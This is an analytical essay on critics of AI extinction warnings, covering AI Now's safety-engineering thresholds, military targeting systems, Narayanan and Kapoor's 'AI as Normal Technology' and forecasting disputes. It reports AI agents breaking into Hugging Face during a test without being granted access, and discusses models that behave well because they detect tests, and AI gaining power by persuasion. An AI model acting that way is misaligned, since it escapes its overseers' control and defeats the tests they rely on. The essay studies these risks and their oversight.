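OpenAI and Anthropic had the same motive for warning that a model was too dangerous for general release, but only OpenAI's warning was empty, so motive is a poor guide to whether such warnings are true. In 2019 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous. It released the model later, and as The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* put it, nothing happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and gave access to a few vetted companies. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist,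 called the announcement "a marketing post", according to the AI Now Institute, and asked for the information outsiders would need to check it. She was right to ask, but three months later OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, so models really had become able to do this kind of thing.

A critic would need more than a motive to show that corporate interests produced a belief rather than just benefited from it. Private documents would be the best evidence. Tobacco companies' internal papers showed that they knew smoking was deadly while they denied it in public. The equivalent here would be a memo in which executives who warn of extinction admit they think the risk is negligible. AI Now's chapter cites nothing like that.

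The critics have some evidence that companies' warnings change with their commercial interests. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We face existential risk", but by April 2026, when investors were thinking about stock market listings, he and his rivals were mostly talking about jobs and cybersecurity. Companies do seem to choose which dangers to publicise, but this doesn't show that the dangers they stop mentioning have gone away.

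A final question is whether people hold the belief when they gain nothing from it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which is hostile to the warnings, notes that Nick Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014 and that Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely. A resignation also set off the alarm of September 2026, when a young researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Leaving isn't always a sacrifice, though. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. But it also argues that the warnings are terrible marketing, since they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow fast enough to justify their valuations.

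Prospect's essay suggests that the technology giants have come to believe their own myth. That may be true, but it makes the objection very hard to test. If cynical warnings are evidence of corporate self-interest, and sincere ones are evidence that self-interest has led companies to deceive themselves, no warning could count against the objection.

The sincerity of warnings about AI is also weak evidence that they are correct. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that people have overlooked a third possibility, that the warnings are honest but wrong.

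The evidence suggests that commercial interest affects how loudly companies repeat the claim, but gives little reason to think that commercial interest produced it. The political objection works better against what the companies ask for. Kak argued in September 2026 that doomsday warnings let companies pose as the only people able to solve a problem they created. Her colleague Boyan Milanov argued that when companies call for regulation, they are trying to set their own standards. People can agree that the risk needs to be addressed and still refuse to let the companies write the rules.

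### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Khlaaf, a safety engineer who left OpenAI in 2021, has spent much of her time at AI Now working on what the code should contain. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then helped invent modern risk analysis.

Starr thought that in a democracy the engineer's role ends with estimating how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill. Society, through legislators and regulators, then decides how much of that risk to tolerate. That decision sets a threshold above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the level of everyday risk that people already accept.

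Suppose a chemical reactor overheats about once every two years. Each time, an automatic system should shut it down, and if the system fails, the explosion kills the technician who works beside the reactor. Without the shutdown system, her risk of death is 0.5 a year. To meet Starr's limit of 0.0001 a year, the system may fail no more than 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of the times it is needed, or once in 5,000.

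Engineers sort such requirements into Safety Integrity Levels (SIL). Khlaaf and Myers West give the failure rates for each level, and the last column here applies them to the technician.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Technician's risk of death each year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
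| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000 |

The reactor needs a SIL 3 system, and the plant's owners have to show that they have one. If they relied on testing alone, they would need about 15,000 realistic trials without a failure to be as confident as the hospital was about its tuberculosis software. In practice they also work out how each valve and sensor could fail and how those failures could combine, which lets engineers estimate the likelihood of accidents that have never happened. They set this out in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

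If the owners replaced the shutdown system with an AI model that notices the overheating 98 per cent of the time, it would reach only SIL 1. The technician's risk would be 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent a year. That is a hundred times Starr's limit, which is enough to reject the model without a theory of machine understanding.

### Why the companies' thresholds fall short

AI companies' own frameworks mostly list dangerous abilities and the precautions a company will take if a model acquires them. Khlaaf and Myers West think these frameworks use the vocabulary of safety engineering without the substance.

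They object first that the frameworks set no numerical target. An "affirmative case", as companies use the term, is supposed to support claims such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but nobody has defined such a catastrophe or said how unlikely it must be. A reactor's owners could not get a licence by promising that it would not have a major explosion.

The frameworks also fail to separate setting a target from meeting it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as Khlaaf and Myers West read it, used a safety case to help decide how robust a model's safeguards should be. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit somebody else has already set. If the company chooses that limit while writing the safety case, the safety case shows very little.

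Like Gebru and Torres, Khlaaf and Myers West object to tests not tied to a specific use. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. Yet companies and governments cite scores on general puzzles as evidence that a model could help run a military command. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the popular standard that a system should do at least as well as the average person. AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do, so a system with a similar error rate can pose very different dangers.

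Their last objection is political. Setting a limit on deaths means making a decision about other people's lives, and Starr thought it autocratic to leave that decision to technical experts. Khlaaf and Myers West want public bodies that include legislators, judges and civil society to set the limits for AI. Their proposal is hard to disagree with, whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction.

At least some of the frameworks have become weaker since they wrote in April 2025. According to gcoleman86's 2026 newsletter *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up*, the Future of Life Institute's index of company safety practices found in July 2026 that firms had abandoned promises to pause if their models came near dangerous levels of ability.

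### Who has to prove what

Khlaaf's standard creates more difficulty for her view of extinction than she seems to acknowledge. In September 2026 she told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they don't become like religious arguments, and she told Nature that talk of AI wiping out humanity was "fear-mongering". She was asking the people who warn of the danger to prove it.

Safety engineering puts the burden of proof on a plant's owners. A reactor explosion goes on the list of hazards if it is a credible result of how the plant works, even if nobody has proved that it will happen. The owners then have to show that an explosion is rare enough, and they don't get a licence if they reply that nobody can calculate the probability.

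Carlsmith's original estimate shows how strict this standard would be. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent a year if spread evenly over 49 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, which his definition doesn't require, each person's risk would be ten times Starr's limit. Many regulators are also stricter about accidents that kill a lot of people at once. Khlaaf would fairly object that 5 per cent is a guess, not an engineering estimate, but a regulator with no better figure would have no grounds for approving the system.

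In 2025 Max Tegmark, a leading campaigner on AI extinction risk, and three MIT students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a future superintelligence will escape human control. They named it after Arthur Compton, the physicist who calculated the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark puts the probability of losing control above 90 per cent. That estimate is weak by Khlaaf's standard, because Compton was working with known physics, whereas nobody has a tested account of how a superintelligence would fail.

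Khlaaf and Myers West's paper mostly supports the fourth premise of the existential-risk argument, that people would fail to notice or correct a problem in time. They describe an industry that cannot show its systems are safe, and governments that let it assess its own systems. They come close to the second premise when they argue that a system can do harm by carrying out its intended purpose.

They dismiss the third premise, that systems would seek resources and resist correction, as a "speculative ascription of autonomy" without arguing the point. They challenge the first by saying that the neural networks behind current models cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data. The break-in at Hugging Face refutes this claim if such tasks include finding previously unknown flaws, and if they don't, models with this limit could still do a great deal of damage.

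They clearly ask for more caution than the companies do about using AI in weapons, power stations and other critical systems, because hardly any current model could meet even the easier levels in the table. They ask for less caution about building models, because a safety case applies to a stated use, while the companies' frameworks, however vague, apply to what a model can do before anyone has bought it.

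The July break-in happened during a test, when the model had no customers. Khlaaf said afterwards that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well short of Hugging Face's data. She may well be right, and if so, the obvious lesson is to treat a company's testing site like a chemical plant, with its own limits. The Bloomberg article that quoted her had the headline that the hack showed humans can keep AI in check, but in this case people could have stopped the agents and did not.

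### Models that choose targets

Six months before the paper on safety thresholds, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers were neglecting the AI that armies were already using for surveillance and finding targets. The policy debate had focused instead on whether AI might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

Their main example is Gaza, where the Israeli army used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to help choose whom and what to bomb, with many civilian deaths. Khlaaf and her co-authors acknowledge that these are not foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, but treat them as a precedent. In the 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West add that the army also used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models are poor at Arabic. Translation errors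 can have serious consequences, as when a Palestinian man was arrested over a mistranslated "good morning". Another Israeli algorithm estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, which missed children who had none.

*Mind the Gap* is particularly good on how the focus on exotic weapons affected the law. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model had used that much, so the rule did not cover the models that armed forces were using. Khlaaf and her co-authors want governments to focus on data instead. Commercial models contain personal information about millions of people, no known method reliably keeps it from leaking, and an enemy could use it to find targets. They suggest keeping personal data out of training and separating military models from commercial ones.

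They are less convincing when they argue that keeping a model's weights secret is futile because attackers can extract what they need by querying it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies they cite, describes extracting only part of a model, while someone who stole the weights would have all of it.

*Mind the Gap* makes a priority objection to the argument that misuse of AI could lead to catastrophe. In 2024 Khlaaf and her co-authors could reasonably call the biological threat hypothetical. The virology result from the first section makes that harder to say now, although the evidence that AI gives weapon-makers practical help remains mixed. Targeting systems, by contrast, have already killed people. A government can regulate both, but Gaza is about as strong a case as the priority objection will ever have.

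Khlaaf and Myers West end the 2025 paper by saying that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present". Unlike Carlsmith, they use "existential risks" to mean deaths in war. They also warn of "a loss of human control" over the use of force, which is much closer to Carlsmith's meaning.

### What AI safety researchers reply

Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a useful critic because she agrees with much of this. Khlaaf and Myers West cite her earlier complaint that company frameworks lack clear measurements. Kasirzadeh (2025) argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that AI developers should learn from aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where engineers build in spare capacity, watch for faults and update the rules as evidence arrives. But she also wants AI developers to consider unlikely catastrophes.

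She also disputes the view that the AI safety field is obsessed with doom. She and Bálint Gyevnár reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risk. The review included safety-engineering journals, and AI companies publish much of their work without peer review, so it describes the academic field better than the laboratories that Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticise.

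The safety engineer Ibrahim Habli and his colleagues are among the researchers who have tried to write safety cases for general-purpose AI. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge their attempt but object that it still has no numerical limit and lets AI advisers judge what is acceptable.

A more basic difficulty is that a capable system may behave well because it is being tested, as Cohen and his colleagues argue in *Science*. The 15,000 trials of the shutdown system are informative because a valve cannot detect that it is being tested. If a system can detect tests, a long run of successes might instead measure its ability to recognise them. Safety engineers could answer, without contradiction, that they would never license such a component, but that rule would exclude far more than Khlaaf and Myers West discuss.

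### Where the two camps agree

Khlaaf and Tegmark want a number from the companies for different reasons, but the two camps share several other demands, most clearly independent inspection. In Nature in September 2026, Khlaaf argued that AI companies, like airlines and banks, should face independent oversight and real penalties. Three months earlier, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, had released a draft bill that would make developers of the most advanced models hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions were good enough. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the final bill would fulfil many safety advocates' biggest wishes if it made companies obey the auditors.

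The bill's auditors would look for catastrophic risks in a model, while Khlaaf's would check whether a system is reliable enough for its intended use.

State law divides AI Now and safety advocates more. In May 2025 Kak testified to Congress against a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The ban would also have covered the kind of state law on advanced AI that safety advocates value, such as California's SB 53, so both camps then had an interest in stopping it. The 2026 bill offered safety advocates strong federal auditing in return for a three-year ban on state laws about developing models. They split over it, with some thinking the auditing was worth accepting the ban because time was short. The trade would make less sense for an organisation like AI Now, whose concerns include hospitals, schools and workplaces, because critics said the ban could also block some state laws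 on child safety.

Both camps worry about concentrated power. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that people pay too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies or politicians entrench themselves. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he also called an international agreement the rational course for governments, whereas AI Now expects warnings of extinction to feed an arms race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, listed concentrated power among the main dangers in its July 2026 plan for slowing down AI.

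The details of that plan show how far apart the two camps still are. A Japanese account, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, describes a pause agreed by the United States and China in 2029, followed by years in which governments cap what AI can do. The plan would spread computing power among many countries to prevent rule by a few technology bosses. By 2035 AI and robots would do about 85 per cent of the work, and each American would receive a dividend of around a million dollars a year. AI Now objects that talk of AGI treats workers as people to whom a great transformation happens. The dividend would make that transformation easier to bear, but workers would still have had little say in it.

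The two camps also draw different crowds. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In October, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York. The AI Now Institute reported that the audience spilled onto the balconies. Mayor Zohran Mamdani used the event to back a much larger moratorium on new data centres. Someone who fears extinction could also support the moratorium, since it would slow the training of larger models. A month earlier, Big Technology had predicted that the researchers' warnings might lead to this kind of pause.

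## The essay "AI as Normal Technology": an argument about speed and control

Staff at the AI Now Institute mostly ask who controls AI and who gains from warnings about existential risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the warnings may be honest but wrong, and they dispute the forecast itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the economy and stayed under human control. They call this a worldview and present it as the median outcome, without giving a probability. Few critics have answered the existential-risk argument so directly, so it matters whether these two belong with the foundation-funded critics.

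### Who paid for the essay

Little on record places Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among the foundation-funded critics. The acknowledgements in "AI as Normal Technology" list reviewers, editors and workshop participants but no funder. They wrote the essay for a project on AI and democratic freedoms at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and the project page lists no outside donor either.

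Narayanan and Kapoor have a few links to the foundations through their employers. The Knight Foundation, which set up the institute with Columbia, also donated to the 2017 Ethics and Governance fund, as did Omidyar Network. Narayanan held a research post at the institute in 2022–23. Kapoor was a senior fellow at Mozilla, whose foundation later joined Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network in Humanity AI. His other fellowship, at Princeton, is named after Laurance Rockefeller, a different source from the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported DAIR. These links don't show that Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar Network paid for the essay, and Humanity AI did not exist when the essay came out.

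The essay is therefore more useful as a comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor share many of the grantees' worries, including inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, but they mostly address technical premises and say very little about anyone's motives. This is the difference one would expect if funders' preferences push grantees towards political objections. But a computer science professor would probably focus on technical questions regardless of who funded him.

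### Why better models may change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into methods, applications and adoption, which people tend to lump together. If a laboratory published a better kind of language model, turning it into software for dispatching ambulances might take two years. The ambulance service might then need ten years to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its regulator. People benefit or suffer mainly at the adoption stage, so even a sudden advance in methods would affect them gradually.

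Their best evidence comes from decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. With colleagues, they had listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems ran on regression and other decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a large part of the reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave outside the laboratory. A sepsis prediction tool sold by Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

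Adoption is also slow where the stakes are lower. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around the production line.

There is also a limit on how quickly AI applications can be developed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers can't let a car learn by crashing a million times.

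Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute most of the first premise, and they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They dispute the fourth premise, that people would fail to notice or correct a problem in time. For example, a hospital group that introduces an AI prescriber one ward at a time over 12 years should find a dangerous fault by the third ward, long before the system reaches the two-hundredth.

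The hospital will find the fault only if the fault shows up early. A system that prescribes well until it runs all 200 wards would earn the hospital's trust over those 12 years.

### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. An engineer today has much the same brain as a Stone Age hunter, but she can dam a river because she has better tools and more knowledge. So they argue that an AI system should be compared with people who are using AI themselves, and they doubt that the system would surpass those people in any useful sense.

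A grandmaster adds almost nothing to a good chess program, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. When part of a job is too fast for people, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate that part and keep control of the rest.

They then describe the fear of losing control as an argument in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems growing power, and growing power leads to loss of control. In their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means training systems to have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting access, money and authority, without which even a very capable system can do little.

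The essay's answer to the first premise is only partial. Comparing AI with people who have AI helps only if the people's AI is reliable. If an auditor's AI assistant has the same hidden fault as the system she is auditing, the two of them are not much of a check on that system.

A system might also gain power by persuading people to give it some. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They give little weight to experiments in which a chatbot persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people give to charity anyway. That is fair, but dangerous persuasion seldom asks for an obvious sacrifice. A night-shift technician who resets a password after a convincing fake message from head office believes he is doing his job, so an intruder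 could get in this way even if the prediction is right.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of the second premise, that developers cannot reliably give systems the goals they intend. They consider training a model to refuse harmful requests inherently brittle, because the harm usually depends on context the model lacks. For example, a model may write a persuasive email without any information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. They want the main protections to be outside the model, so that safety depends less on the model's goals.

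Suppose a charity lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent has access to one account holding £20,000, but not to the reserves. Payments to a new supplier are delayed for 24 hours so that staff can cancel them. If the agent makes more than 40 payments in an hour, the account freezes. A much simpler program checks each payment against an invoice, and an accountant reviews a sample every month. Security and safety engineers have used most of these safeguards for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out one popular safeguard, having a person approve every action, because that person would soon approve things without reading them.

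Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep AI under control mostly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and that regulators will deal with the rest. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been careful and leads the field, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and General Motors gave up on Cruise after Cruise lost its licence. They admit that the market did not reward caution in social media. It is easier to assign blame for a car crash than for the effects of recommendation algorithms on teenagers, which researchers still dispute.

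"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis because the field involves secrecy and pressures of its own. The targeting systems used in Gaza show that this is a serious gap, since mistakes don't put an army out of business as they can a company.

The essay is weakest on the third premise, that systems with the wrong goals would seek resources and resist correction. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss it using an old thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They respond by imagining a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible". They argue that if it ran red lights or shoplifted, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

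That argument addresses a machine that takes instructions too literally, but not one that recognises a test and behaves well because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this second possibility, known as deceptive alignment, "a mere engineering problem". They point out that people can inspect a model's internal workings, unlike a spy's, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Both are reasons for hope, but neither is a working method, and they had said that keeping control would not need a technical breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes that claim. Its author also argues that AI could have a gradual impact at first without being a normal technology in the end.

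Narayanan and Kapoor also give catastrophic misalignment a low priority because they consider it a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. They put it in the same category as the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or it wasn't, and more observations settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation would show whether a war is coming.

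The distinction is sound, but a risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large. Astronomers responded to YR4 by continuing to watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research, but they want more of it to address questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

The fifth premise, about how bad a loss of control could be, gets no direct answer. They expect the control to hold.

### Resilience before restriction

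Governments could limit who gets powerful AI through export controls, licences for developers or a ban on releasing models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the policy on nuclear weapons, and they expect it to fail because many organisations already publish their methods, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licences. It could also do damage by leaving a few companies to supply everybody. A flaw in one model would then affect everything built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through offices that all ran Windows.

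"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover. To counter misuse, it proposes stopping a would-be poisoner when he tries to buy materials and equipment, where controls work whether he learned his chemistry from a chatbot or a library. Against phishing, it recommends email filters, safer browsers and staff training. It also argues that defenders should have the best AI, so that a software company can find the holes in its own product before attackers do.

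Some of this advice, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government, would be good whoever is right about AI. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, notes that the argument doesn't apply to laws against harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. In that respect the essay is compatible with nearly everything Ford and MacArthur fund.

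Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage competition, including the open release of models, and they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would not recall copies already released. How likely they are to be wrong therefore matters more for this decision than for any other in the essay. They decline to give a probability, for reasons they had explained the year before.

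### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing policy on such probabilities. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and that a probability counts as a reason only if it is justified. They know of three possible ways to justify one.

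Inductive estimation is one way to arrive at a probability, and it needs a group of similar past events. An insurer can price cover for a 19-year-old driver because thousands of other 19-year-olds have driven in the same city. Choosing a slightly different comparison group might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a system that escapes control.

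Deductive estimation uses a reliable model of a process to calculate a probability. Large asteroid strikes are too rare to count, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and understand how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain and then ask when developers will have that much. Even if the assumption is right, this gives only a date for AGI and no information about what would happen next.

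That leaves subjective estimation, in which somebody with good judgement names a figure. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter | Expected deaths at the median, with 8 billion people alive |
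|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% | 240 million |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% | 30 million |

A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12 per cent or above, and another quarter gave estimates of 0.25 per cent or below. The first figure is 48 times the second, and they correspond to 960 million and 20 million expected deaths. Hardly anyone changed their mind, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

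Narayanan and Kapoor show why a government can't just listen to the forecasters with the best records when the event is rare. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that he never goes below 1 per cent, so he overstates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times over. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

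These numbers are so large partly because the calculation is based on the two men answering different questions, so one may get easier ones. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. The conclusion still holds, because nobody has a record that long either.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People often go into AI research because they think AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment. Scoring rules may push estimates up further, since one common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says "zero" and is wrong. They argue that forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruists and so probably lean toward high estimates too. That last point fits poorly with the tournament, where forecasters gave much lower figures than the AI experts.

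Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check over time who was right about AI progress. She sees them as adding to scenarios and verbal predictions. Her point about accountability works better for questions that resolve in two years than for extinction by 2100.

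The best reply, as with Khlaaf's version of the objection, is that a cheap precaution can be justified without an accurate estimate of the risk. Suppose one surveyor thinks an old dam has a 1 in 20 chance of failing this year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 2,000. A failure would cost the valley £400 million, so the expected loss is £20 million on the first estimate and £200,000 on the second. A £50,000 siren that would halve the damage is worth buying whichever surveyor is right. Draining the reservoir for £5 million is worth it only if the first surveyor is closer to the truth.

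Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that hold up under different assumptions about AI. They oppose drastic restrictions unless someone gives a better reason than a guess about the risk. But leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision, and it rests on an unstated guess that the lower estimates of the risk are closer to the truth. The same problem arises when they recommend open models or predict that restricting AI would make the risks worse. They have no more past cases or tested theory to support those predictions than forecasters of existential risk have to support theirs.

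### What the AI 2027 authors dispute

The AI Futures Project, whose forecast *AI 2027* came out in the same month as the essay, expects AI to start improving itself within about two to ten years and then pull far ahead of people. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, first disputes the point about slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at hospitals and courts, which are among the most cautious buyers, while the AI 2027 team thinks the least cautious buyers set the pace. Doctors can use a chatbot without a hospital committee's approval, and the team cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

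These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that such counts hide how little most people use it. The AI 2027 authors reply that a few minutes of use can be enough to matter, as when a government aide asks a chatbot just once what tariffs to set.

Their more important claim is that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other adopters. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its own model in its own research. If that research then speeds up, hospitals' slow adoption of AI would not slow it down again.

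They also doubt that the world limits how fast AI can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may show only that today's AI learns inefficiently. This comparison leaves out the 17 years a teenager has already spent learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. But new AI models also start with a great deal of prior training, so this objection may not last.

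In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It depends on a demanding definition of "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist. They also agreed that it would not be one if someone built and deployed them in the next decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

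They all agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests sometimes miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI control over critical systems, and they wanted independent audits, whistleblower protection and monitoring for companies that secretly let AI improve itself. So they all accepted the second premise for current systems.

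The remaining disagreement between the two sides is mostly about dates. The three AI 2027 authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median years for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two sides also disagree about whether outside controls would hold against systems much more capable than people. The essay's examples, which involve shops and self-driving cars, address this part of the existential-risk argument least.

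### What the authors have defended and conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their thesis, renaming their newsletter after the essay and planning a book for 2027. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they told new supporters they might have misunderstood the thesis, which was never about one model. In an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that the thesis would hold even for AI that improves itself, and that he saw no need to pause AI or ban open models.

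In a passage quoted in the joint statement, they conceded that their "whole thesis might be wrong" and that this becomes more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

The guide also contains an odd admission that their worldview is "almost tautological". If so, it may fail the test of falsifiability that Khlaaf set for warnings of extinction. Slow adoption of AI would fit the thesis, and fast adoption could always be explained by saying that people haven't yet learned to use it well. The joint statement helps by naming something that would refute the thesis, though only within ten years. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, Narayanan has also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

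### Two predictions in 2026

The prediction about adoption has held up well in the ordinary economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace it would take about 13 more years for every firm to use it, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. The gap between methods and results is clearest in programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

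AI companies appear to be adopting AI much faster. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the programming study suggests that a lot of code need not mean a lot of progress. Still, a change of that size in about 15 months is much faster than electrification. This use of AI is the main concern in *AI 2027*, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about areas where adoption has been slow.

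The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a bigger problem for the essay because it happened without any adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, and much less from developing it. Running thousands of agents in a test could be considered a kind of deployment, but then deployment can happen in an afternoon, without the years of gradual learning that were supposed to make it safe.

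The prediction about control has a more mixed record. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a system would be shown to work on small jobs before anyone gave it access to important ones. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone granting them access. Anthropic has disclosed similar break-ins, so it is hard to blame this on one careless company.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that agents trained to maximise a single reward over a long period would, in the real world, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". In July the agents were both ineffective and dangerous when they broke into a real company without improving their scores.

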